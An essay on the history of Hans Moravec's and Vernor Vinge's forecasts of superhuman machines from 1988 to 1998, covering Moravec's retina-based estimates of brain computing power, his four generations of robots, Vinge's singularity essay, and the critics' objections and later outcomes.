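# Moravec's and Vinge's forecasts of superhuman machines, 1988 to 1998, and what early AI safety took from them

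## Who were Moravec and Vinge, and what did they publish?

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent his academic career at Carnegie Mellon University. Vernor Vinge, who died in 2024, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In books, essays and talks between 1983 and 1998, both forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and that humans would then no longer be the main bearers of civilisation. Moravec expected robots to take over gradually over about half a century, and he welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Vinge expected an abrupt change, probably between 2005 and 2030, and thought nobody could predict what would follow. He feared it about as much as he hoped for it.

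Others had predicted superhuman machines before Moravec and Vinge. But the two men knew each other's work, and the people who began to worry about the safety of such machines around 2000 had read both.

### Two careers

Moravec, born in Kautzen, Austria, on 30 November 1948, grew up in Montreal. According to his CV, Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*, he built his first robot at ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, and later won science fair prizes for a light-following electronic turtle and a robot hand. Some of this came out of science fiction. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that the book that stayed with him was A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, in which a giant thinking computer oversees the games that settle everyone's social rank. (He also said that as a child he was disappointed to find out that he wasn't a robot.)

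Moravec took his doctorate at Stanford in 1980, with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as one of his two advisers. His thesis project was a robot with a television camera, which a large computer steered by remote control through cluttered obstacle courses. Each course took about five hours. He directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon from 1980 to 2005, the period in which he published his forecasts. Most of the lab's money came from the US Navy's research office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial mobile robots.

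That job seems to have shaped his view of what was holding robots back. He told Blair that engineers could already build pretty good wheels, legs and sensors, and that robots were not moving around among people because "the computation isn't up to it". This is why he habitually counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which gave him one scale for computers and nervous systems. If computing power is what robots lack, and it grows at a steady rate, one can predict when they will have enough.

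Vinge was four years older than Moravec. He was born on 2 October 1944 in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and published his first story, "Apartness", in 1965, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). He earned a PhD in mathematics from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971 and began teaching at San Diego State the next year. He retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. His novella *True Names* (1981) is an early and much admired picture of what people later called cyberspace. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and *Rainbows End* (2006) each won the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* reported that his friend and fellow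 novelist David Brin announced the death.

### What they inherited

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, Vinge said he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. About ten years later, while preparing an essay for NASA, he looked for precursors and cited a memoir about John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and did much to shape the modern computer. Nothing in this account suggests that Vinge got the word from von Neumann, whom he credited afterwards as a predecessor.

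In his memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) gave one sentence to a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the resulting changes in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Later writers tend to print this as a saying of von Neumann's, but it's unclear whose phrasing it is, because Ulam put no quotation marks round it, though he did quote von Neumann directly in the sentence before. The surrounding passage isn't about machines. Ulam had just described von Neumann's worry that a future civilisation might stop caring about abstract science. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at zero, and where the formula that works everywhere else gives no answer.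 That is close to Vinge's idea of a limit on prediction, but it doesn't include a cause, as Vinge noticed. Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary technical progress that had become too fast to follow, while for Vinge the singularity happens because technology produces something smarter than people.

The cause came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1966), in a paper that Vinge and others date to 1965, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument from there is short:

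- Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
- So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
- The better machines could do the same again, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd condition because it relies on the machine being willing to explain how to control it, rather than on the builders knowing how, and so presupposes some of the cooperativeness that the control was meant to secure.

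A Gizmodo article pointed out that people who quote Good almost always drop the docility clause, along with the first sentence of his paper, which claimed that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge quoted the clause in full, but complained that Good had not followed up the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He left out the opening sentence, and with it Good's view that not building the machine was the greater danger. He also quoted Good's forecast that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which by then had seven years left.

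Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, traced Good's idea of an intelligence explosion back to a text Good wrote in 1959. He also found that Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage "take control". It is less clear how much of this reached Moravec. The paper he gave at the same NASA meeting as Vinge cites neither Good nor von Neumann. Its references are to robotics, cybernetics and AI programs, and to his own book.

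### From *Omni* to *Mind Children*

Vinge first published his idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own non-fiction, he called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". (His obituary in *Locus* wrongly credits his 1993 essay with introducing the concept.) He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, that history would then have reached "a kind of singularity", and that the transition would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

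Vinge built the plot of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) around the difficulty. A few people who have skipped forward through time in stasis fields emerge to find no other humans on Earth, and they argue about where everyone went. One possible answer is the singularity, which would have happened while they were in stasis. The novel never shows it, which fits Vinge's view of what a writer could honestly do with such an event.

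Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) two years later, in October, and German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and Italian translations followed. The German publisher changed the subtitle, "the future of robot and human intelligence", to describe a race between the two. In the book Moravec plotted the growth of computing power, estimated the power of the brain and predicted when computers would match it. He called the machines that would come after that date "mind children" and regarded them as humanity's offspring by culture instead of by genes. Publication by a university press gave these ideas some standing, and Moravec seems to have enjoyed the line it drew between them and science fiction. In February 1988 he had published three wilder pieces in a science fiction anthology under the title "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction".

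He also wrote about uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, which he often called "downloading". In his best-known version, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who stays conscious throughout. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program to model it, and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly. It then lets the program take over from that layer, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer down. At the end the skull is empty and the patient is in a new body. Moravec thought this was how individual people might keep up with their mind children.

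### The state of the art around 1990

Neither forecast looked likely from the machines of the day, which Moravec described in a talk to NASA, printed in its *Vision-21* (1993). Carnegie Mellon had recently built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, among the best hundred players in the world. Someone had to type in the moves, because a robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. When researchers at MIT and Stanford first attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs in the early 1970s, the robots needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Twenty years later, the best robots had about the computing power of an insect's nervous system, cost as much as a house and were used mainly to paint and weld cars. Reasoning programs had no common sense, so a medical one might prescribe an antibiotic for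 a broken bicycle. Moravec put the ordinary computers of the time a million times ahead of people at arithmetic, about level in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times behind at seeing and moving. He explained that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement but perhaps a hundred thousand to improve rational thought, so the abilities people find effortless are the hard ones to build. These comparisons suited his argument that robotics was the best route to intelligence, but he was also open about the limits of his own robot, which took five hours to cross an obstacle course.

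### VISION-21

Moravec and Vinge both presented their forecasts as keynote speakers at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by the NASA Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute on 30 and 31 March 1993. The foreword of the proceedings places it in a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, while the agency's catalogue entry, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), places it at the research center itself. It was meant to stimulate thinking about the science needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. The organisers wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. Moravec was a roboticist who had also been among the first to propose tethers for moving cargo in orbit, and Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who wrote novels. The other two speakers were Carol Stoker, who worked on remote-controlled exploration of Mars, and Myron Krueger, a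 founder of virtual reality. All four also took part in a panel discussion, where Moravec and Vinge could respond to each other directly.

Moravec's talk, "The Universal Robot", was about a mass-produced general-purpose machine. He expected it to appear in a crude form between 2000 and 2010 and to reason like a human by 2030 to 2040. He had already published articles under that title in at least five places since 1991, among them the science fiction magazine *Analog* and the house journal of Siemens. Vinge's paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), was new, and it's the text people now mean when they speak of his forecast. He wrote in the abstract that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

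Vinge relied on Moravec for his timing. He based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children*. He also cited the book for the estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, and reported that most participants in a workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992 had agreed with it. Counted from the workshop, that gives 2002 to 2032, a range that contains Vinge's own window of 2005 to 2030. The participants' agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Moravec had been on sabbatical at Thinking Machines from October 1991 until that same August and may have persuaded his hosts. Either way, the two forecasts are not independent on timing, because Vinge relied on Moravec's estimates. But Vinge drew his own conclusion from them. He expected superhuman intelligence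 earlier than Moravec, who presented at the same meeting as Vinge, expected robots that reason like humans.

A shorter version of Vinge's essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a countercultural magazine about tools and ideas for which Moravec had written in 1989. The essay's header describes the text as "slightly changed". *Technological Singularity* omits the abstract and several asides, including the passage on how wonderful it would be to have a willing slave with a thousand times one's own abilities. It also omits the reference to Moravec for the hardware curve but keeps the one for the ten-to-forty-year estimate. Magazine readers could therefore easily miss how much of the date came from *Mind Children*.

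### *Robot*

Moravec had meanwhile announced a second book, *The Age of Mind*, which Bantam was to publish early in 1994. His list of publications includes no book of that name. Oxford University Press instead published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* in November 1998, which probably grew out of the same project. *Publishers Weekly* reviewed it on 5 October 1998 and the *Washington Post* on 8 November. Many people nevertheless date it to 1999, when some of its most prominent reviews ran, in the *New York Times* in January and *Nature* in February.

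On his web page for *Robot*, Moravec presented the book as an update and expansion of *Mind Children*, with ten more years of evidence. Since 1988, machines had beaten the world chess champion, driven vans across thousands of miles of public road and found proofs that mathematicians had sought for half a century. Moravec credited much of this progress to computers about a hundred times more powerful than before. He still expected robots to match human intelligence in less than fifty years, and he added proposals for how people might live comfortably in an economy that no longer needed their work. He also posted a copy of Vinge's magazine essay in the book's online supplement, and in February 1999 he wrote a short mathematical note, "Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity".

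## How did Moravec work out when machines would match the brain?

To predict the date, Moravec needed to know how much computing it would take to do a brain's work and how fast computing was getting cheaper. He estimated the brain's work from the retina and read the rate off a chart of computer prices. The rest of the forecast, including the four generations of robots that were to lead up to human level, depends on these two numbers.

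### From the retina to the brain

Nobody could count the computations in a whole brain. Moravec therefore looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job researchers already understood, and asked how many instructions a computer would need for the same job. The retina suited him because it is an outlying part of the brain that is easy to study, and because robot vision programs do something very similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the sum:

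- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image.
- Each fibre does this about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection.
- So a computer needs a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina.

Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina to the whole brain by size. In *Mind Children* he compared numbers of neurons, took the brain to be about 10,000 times the size of the retina, and arrived at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) he equated this with ten thousand Cray 2s, which were among the leading supercomputers of the time.

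For *Robot*, Moravec raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, to 100 trillion operations a second (100 million MIPS), but kept his figure for the retina the same. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that he now compared volumes instead of neuron counts, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than neurons in the retina. He estimated that the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. He defended the switch in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), an exchange with readers of the journal that published his 1998 paper. He argued that one large neuron uses as much tissue and energy as two neurons half its size, so evolution should have made the most of each cubic millimetre rather than each cell.

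The new ratio is rough. In *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec), a December 1999 magazine article, he compared the brain and retina by weight, counting only the thin layer of the retina that processes images, which weighs about 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives 75 million MIPS, and he rounded this up to 100 million. The 1998 paper describes a whole retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and those measurements could give a ratio as low as 30,000. Moravec was estimating only to the nearest power of ten.

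Moravec had in mind efficient programs that would produce the same results as groups of about a thousand neurons, by whatever method suits a computer. Vision researchers had written such programs for the retina's job, but nobody had written them for most of the brain, and the estimate assumes that somebody could. He didn't claim that a computer with 100 million MIPS could simulate a brain cell by cell. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that power allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little, since a real neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second.

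Moravec had some evidence from robotics for the low end of the scale. With 1 MIPS a robot could track a white line, with 10 MIPS it could follow patches of grey, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of space and 10,000 enough to find objects in clutter. At that point, he wrote, "the data fades", and his estimate for the human brain is another 10,000 times higher.

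Chess seemed to offer a check at higher computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position. For chess only, Deep Blue therefore matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support for his estimate. This support is weak because he had no independent measure of how efficiently a brain plays chess. With his older brain figure of 10 million MIPS, he could have called an efficiency of one third plausible in the same way.

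He also compared the memory of brains and computers. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of *Robot*, describes how Moravec found the same ratio in personal computers. People thought the half-MIPS Macintosh was very fast with an eighth of a megabyte of memory and very slow with four megabytes, and manufacturers learned to stay close to one megabyte per MIPS. The two ratios agree, but the brain's ratio depends on a guess of one byte per synapse.

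### From computing power to a date

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. That is one doubling every two years. By 1998 he had plotted 150 computers built since 1900 by how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. The doubling time had shrunk from two years to 18 months in the 1980s, and to a year in the 1990s.

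The wait for a brain-sized computer is then the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(power needed ÷ power available). A personal computer of 1997 had about 100 MIPS. It fell short of the original brain figure by a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings, and of the revised figure by a factor of a million, or 19.9 doublings. Raising the brain estimate tenfold therefore adds only 3.3 doublings. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings. The dates in the table follow from this arithmetic.

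| Shortfall | Doubling every 2 years | Every 18 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000-fold, from 1997 (brain at 10 million MIPS) | 2030 | 2022 | 2014 |
| Millionfold, from 1997 (brain at 100 million MIPS) | 2037 | 2027 | 2017 |
| Ten-billionfold, from 1993 (Vinge's worst case) | 2059 | 2043 | 2026 |

This is why Moravec could be relaxed about how crude his brain estimate was. A tenfold error moves the date by three to seven years, and even the worst case moves it only by decades. The growth rate matters much more, and he was not consistent about it. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that computer power had doubled every year in the 1990s and that "at the present pace" the remaining millionfold gap would take 30 or 40 years to close. But a millionfold increase is twenty doublings, which would take twenty years at that pace. Thirty or forty years corresponds to the slower rates of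 earlier decades. In the 1998 paper he likewise expected 100 million MIPS in home computers "before 2030", although yearly doubling would have given about 2017. He may have been allowing for a slowdown, though he didn't say so.

Moravec knew the arguments that chip progress would slow. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, engineers had published many articles predicting that miniaturisation was nearly over. Chips then improved faster than before. By 1996 the details were approaching 0.1 micrometres and similar articles were appearing, with warnings about heat, tangled wiring and electrons leaking out of transistors. Moravec replied that the solutions to the earlier problems had existed in research laboratories for years before anyone needed them, and that new candidates already existed, such as switches that work by the interference of electron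 waves. He thought existing techniques would last another decade in any case. He was arguing from one precedent, and he gave no reason why the new devices had to be ready in time.

Moravec also had to explain why the next fifty years should bring so much when the last fifty had produced machines on a level with insects. Many AI researchers found a few centuries more believable. He answered that AI had stalled for thirty of those years because the computers it ran on had not become more powerful. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a research group in the mid-1960s worked on a machine that cost $10 million, and by the late 1980s it worked on one that cost $10,000, but both delivered about 1 MIPS. Researchers had used the gains to get cheaper computers and more of them. After 1990 individual machines began to get more powerful, and programs soon began to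 read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

Moravec had been arguing since his student days about whether computers were powerful enough for intelligence. Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. McCarthy joked that the missing ideas would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec worked on computer vision, where his robot had to process a million points in each image, and he concluded that the computers had far too little power.

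### Four generations of robots

Moravec predicted four generations of universal robots, the last of which would reach human level. Each generation would have a computer as powerful as some animal's nervous system, and would add one new ability.

| Generation and new ability | 1993: dates | 1993: power | 1999: power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: general perception, handling and movement | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS (reptile) | 5,000 MIPS (lizard), by 2010 |
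| Second: learning on the job | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS (mammal) | 100,000 MIPS (mouse) |
| Third: simulating the world | 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS (primate) | 5 million MIPS (monkey) |
| Fourth: reasoning | 2030–2040 | 3 million MIPS (human) | 100 million MIPS (human), by 2040 |

Moravec expected a first-generation robot to have the brain power of a reptile and to follow its programs rigidly. He imagined one banging its elbow on a kitchen cabinet while making beef Stroganoff. The owner would have to find the robot somewhere else to work or ask the manufacturer for new software.

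The second generation of robots would have alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the left hand or the right, each with a number for how desirable it was. Small programs would detect trouble, such as a collision, and lower the numbers of the choices that had just led to it. Others would raise the numbers after a success. After enough collisions with one hand, the robot would use the other, and an owner could train it by telling it "good" or "bad".

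A robot that learns this way has to make its mistakes in a real kitchen. A third-generation robot would rehearse the dish many times in a simulated kitchen and get it right on the first real attempt. It could also preview its actions and imitate a job it had watched someone do. Building the simulator would be a huge undertaking, because somebody would have to supply all the things people know without thinking, such as how hard to turn a tap.

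The fourth generation would add a reasoning program to the simulator. Moravec expected such programs to come from the conventional AI industry, which would have kept improving them. They had been of little use to robots because they needed small amounts of tidy information, while cameras deliver huge amounts of noisy data. The simulator would convert that data into the form the programs needed. It would also help with language: if someone told the robot that the water was running in the bathtub, the robot would simulate the tub filling, foresee the overflow and go and turn off the tap.

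In 1999 Moravec raised the computing power he assigned to each generation by a factor of between about three and 33, but he still expected the first generation by 2010 and the last by 2040. He could keep these dates because hardware had improved faster in the 1990s.

The last row of the 1993 timetable gives a human-class robot 3 million MIPS, but in the same article Moravec puts the human brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. He didn't explain why a robot would need only about a third of the brain's computing power. The number may be missing a zero. A thousandfold increase every twenty years is about thirtyfold every ten, and the first three generations increase by that factor, from 1,000 to 30,000 to 1 million. The next step would be 30 million, three times his figure for the brain. In the 1999 version, he gives 100 million MIPS for both the robot and the brain.

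### Moravec's paradox

The stages begin with seeing and moving and end with reasoning. This order follows from what people now call Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving.

Moravec thought the puzzle disappears if we measure a skill by the computation it takes rather than by how difficult it feels. Calculation was irrelevant to survival, so people do it with equipment that evolved for recognising things and finding their way about. They picture digits as complicated shapes, and according to *Rise of the Robots* they use hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes on a sum that a few hundred rewired neurons could do in milliseconds. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century working out 707 digits of pi by hand and got everything after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Even prodigies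 at mental arithmetic are only about 100 times faster than the average person, while computers are millions or billions of times faster.

In the 1998 paper, Moravec described this as a landscape being flooded by rising computing power. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the mountain peaks. He wrote that the flood had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by then, and that at the present rate it would cover the peaks within another half century.

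Moravec favored starting with robots, although one could accept the paradox and still build reasoning machines first, since they are easier. He thought reasoning was only about a millionth of the whole problem, so a field that worked on reasoning alone would remain confined to that small part. He thought copying the nervous system directly would be too slow, because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious. Robotics could follow the route that evolution had taken, adding one ability at a time. Since every stage had once worked in some animal, a path of small and useful steps had to exist, and researchers could look at the animals for hints. He also had a commercial reason. The user of a desktop computer does the hard parts, typing in the data and acting on the results. A robot has to do these things itself, so every improvement in perception or movement would help to sell it, and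 sales would pay for the next improvement.

### Objections to the estimate

Robin Hanson, later known as an economist of the far future, opened the published commentary on the 1998 paper by asking whether progress in AI depended on the computing power that each researcher had. If so, one could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers on ordinary workstations achieve human-level AI in year 20. If the same budget pays for ten researchers with a $10 million machine each, they have the necessary computing power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. Moravec conceded a good deal here, because he accepted that the number of experiments limits progress as well as the hardware.

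Hanson also had a better objection, to Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with computers. These were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought speed was the limit there, and had chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Progress in the first group could not be used to predict progress in the second. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and that computing power was what limited progress at the time. That was his judgement as a working roboticist, but his examples didn't establish it.

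Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina could stand for the rest of the brain. The retina is flat and very regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same volume. Sandberg made his own estimate from the brain's wiring, assuming 100 million columns of neurons, each connected to about 1 percent of the others, with 100 signals a second on each link. If each signal takes one instruction, the brain needs 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Sandberg also argued from neuron counts that Moravec's figure was too small, but this was a mistake. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which makes the figure too large. Moravec answered that counting signals measures the brain's activity rather than its useful results, and that slow components in a fixed layout may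 need a great many signals to accomplish very little. He admitted that the retina was not typical and that the error could go either way. No comparable program existed for any other part of the brain.

Another reader, Paul Hughes, thought Moravec treated neurons as simple switches and ignored the microtubules inside them, tiny tubes that might do computing of their own. If they did, the estimate would rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from what the whole retina accomplishes, which already includes the contribution of anything inside its cells. This answer works as long as the retina is typical, which Sandberg doubted. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, added that all complex cells have microtubules, including those of creatures without a brain, and that he saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything.

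Duch worried instead that hardware isn't software. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences a second its machines would perform, and little had come of it. He wrote that an intelligent machine needs the right structure as well as speed, and that estimates of speed cover only a small part of the problem. Moravec asked in return whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, whereas he estimated that AI had been working with computers a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. Without the hardware, nobody could even have tested the right structure. This is a good argument that AI was bound to fail before the 1990s, but it doesn't show that AI would succeed once the hardware arrived.

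### Objections to machine minds

Some critics doubted that a computer could have a mind however fast it was. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, and complained that Moravec never told his readers that the idea was controversial. Penrose distinguished three positions:

- Thinking is computation, and any machine that runs the right program is conscious. This was Moravec's view.
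- A computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, but the simulation would not be conscious or understand anything. Penrose attributed this view to the philosopher John Searle.
- Conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce, so even the simulation would fail. This was Penrose's own view.

Only the last position threatens the forecast. If Searle was right, robots could still overtake people on Moravec's schedule, but they would not be conscious. Penrose called the prospect of conscious beings ruled by "insentient robots" dismal. Searle's view also undermines the gradual brain transfer that Moravec had described, since a patient who lost consciousness a little at a time might be less and less able to notice the loss. If Penrose was right, computers would never achieve real understanding, and people would continue to guide them. If thinking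 is computation after all, Penrose allowed that Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", though he thought too little was known about the brain to base much on the retina.

To support his view, Penrose pointed out that mathematics contains precisely defined procedures that are not computable, and that the laws of physics might be of this kind. That is a possibility but not yet evidence. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, summed up Penrose's books as arguing that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics. Moravec held that there was no good scientific evidence that the brain violates physical law or that computers cannot simulate physical law.

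Penrose also disliked the word "equivalence". Moravec had rated 1980s robots as equal to spiders, but Penrose argued that a general-purpose computer that could do a spider's job would be vastly better than a spider at everything else. Moravec later made a similar point, estimating that a general-purpose machine may need ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task.

The philosopher Colin McGinn raised Searle's argument again in the *New York Times* on 3 January 1999, when he reviewed *Robot* together with books by Ray Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld. According to the subheading of the review, *Hello, HAL* (McGinn, 1999), the three books "find the human brain is in trouble". McGinn seems to have objected more to Moravec's view of consciousness than to his engineering. He called Searle's Chinese Room a "devastating" argument against machine understanding. In this thought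 experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside the room believe they are conversing with someone who understands Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for symbols, understands no more than the person in the room does.

Moravec wrote to the newspaper four days later. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999* (Moravec, 1999), he estimated that the person in the room would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He held that the person is a cog in a vast paper machine, and that the understanding is in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. (At one step a second, 50,000 years is about 1.6 trillion steps, or under 2 percent of what he thought a whole brain does in a second, so he was apparently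 assuming that conversation uses only a small part of the brain.) The figure weakens the intuition Searle relied on, because nobody has reliable intuitions about a system that large. But it won't persuade anyone who accepts Searle's claim that no amount of symbol manipulation adds up to understanding.

He went further in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (Moravec, 1999). Searle held that people really have understanding, while observers merely attribute it to machines. Moravec replied that one ability people attribute to each other is the ability to attribute things. A machine with this ability could attribute beliefs and feelings to itself without any observer, and he thought that having an inner life means doing exactly this.

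Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, had pointed out that if a mind is a matter of interpreting a pattern in the right way, there should also be some interpretation under which the jiggling particles of an ordinary rock are a mind. Putnam found this absurd and gave up the premise, but Moravec accepted the conclusion. He said that such interpretations are too complex for anyone to use, so these minds never affect us, and he devoted the last chapter of *Robot* to the consequences. McGinn called that chapter "bizarre and incomprehensible". A reader who agrees with Putnam can still accept all of Moravec's dates, because they concern what machines will be able to do.

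### How the dates turned out

Moravec had missed some dates before he published *Mind Children*. By his own account, he worked out in 1974 that the brain performed about a trillion operations a second, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by linking a million microprocessors. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he again thought ten years could be enough. No such project followed, and by the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer that could match the brain in about twenty years. *Mind Children* moved the date to 2020 or 2030, for a $10,000 computer. *Robot* predicted a $1,000 computer with ten times the power by about 2030. The date moved back by some forty years between 1974 and 1988, mostly because he stopped assuming that anyone would pay for a crash programme, and then stayed the same.

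The hardware has roughly kept to the later schedule. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million and reached ten trillion operations a second, the figure in *Mind Children*. In 2017 Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games, had a nominal speed of about 11 trillion arithmetic operations a second and cost $699. The RTX 5090 of 2025 passed 100 trillion, the figure in *Robot*, at a list price of $1,999. These figures are generous, because they are peak speeds for doing the same operation on many numbers at once. Moravec ran into this problem in 1992, when he tried a robot program on a machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it. An ordinary processor in a 2025 home computer is still well short of 100 million MIPS, but graphics chips suit today's AI programs, so it seems fair to count them.

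Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec expected. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2010 machines as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Only the vacuuming arrived on time, in a much smaller machine. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, had described a little cleaner with twelve video cameras and 1,000 MIPS that would map a home in three dimensions and empty itself at a docking station. The Roomba, which went on sale in 2002, had no cameras and no map. It bumped into things and turned away, which worked well enough for it to sell by the million. Later models could map rooms and empty themselves. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, a real success in perception and movement, though on roads that their operators have mapped in advance. Humanoid robots are on sale in 2026, but a machine that can dust,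 tidy and take out the rubbish in any house is still not an ordinary appliance. That was a job for the first generation of robots, and by the 1993 timetable the third generation should be arriving now.

Meanwhile, programs without bodies have become fluent in conversation, write software and prove new theorems. Moravec's paradox predicts the theorem proving but not the conversation. He ranked social interaction with hand-eye coordination among the hardest abilities for machines, and expected them to understand language properly only in the fourth generation of robots, which would use a simulator of the physical world to give words meaning. Language programs learned from enormous quantities of text instead. This also settles part of his argument with Hanson, and both men were partly right. Knowledge was a bottleneck, as Hanson suspected, but machines could acquire it by using large amounts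 of computing.

Moravec misjudged who would pay for a large AI computer. David Villa, another reader of the 1998 paper, asked why nobody would immediately spend $20 million or more on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions, and that hardly anyone saw enough need for it. In the paper, he had asked why anyone would tie up such a machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Yet he had also written there that a factory could train a program once on a big computer and then copy it for every customer, with each copy "born" fully educated. Companies now train language programs this way, on computers that cost far more than he had in mind, and each trained program can serve millions of people.

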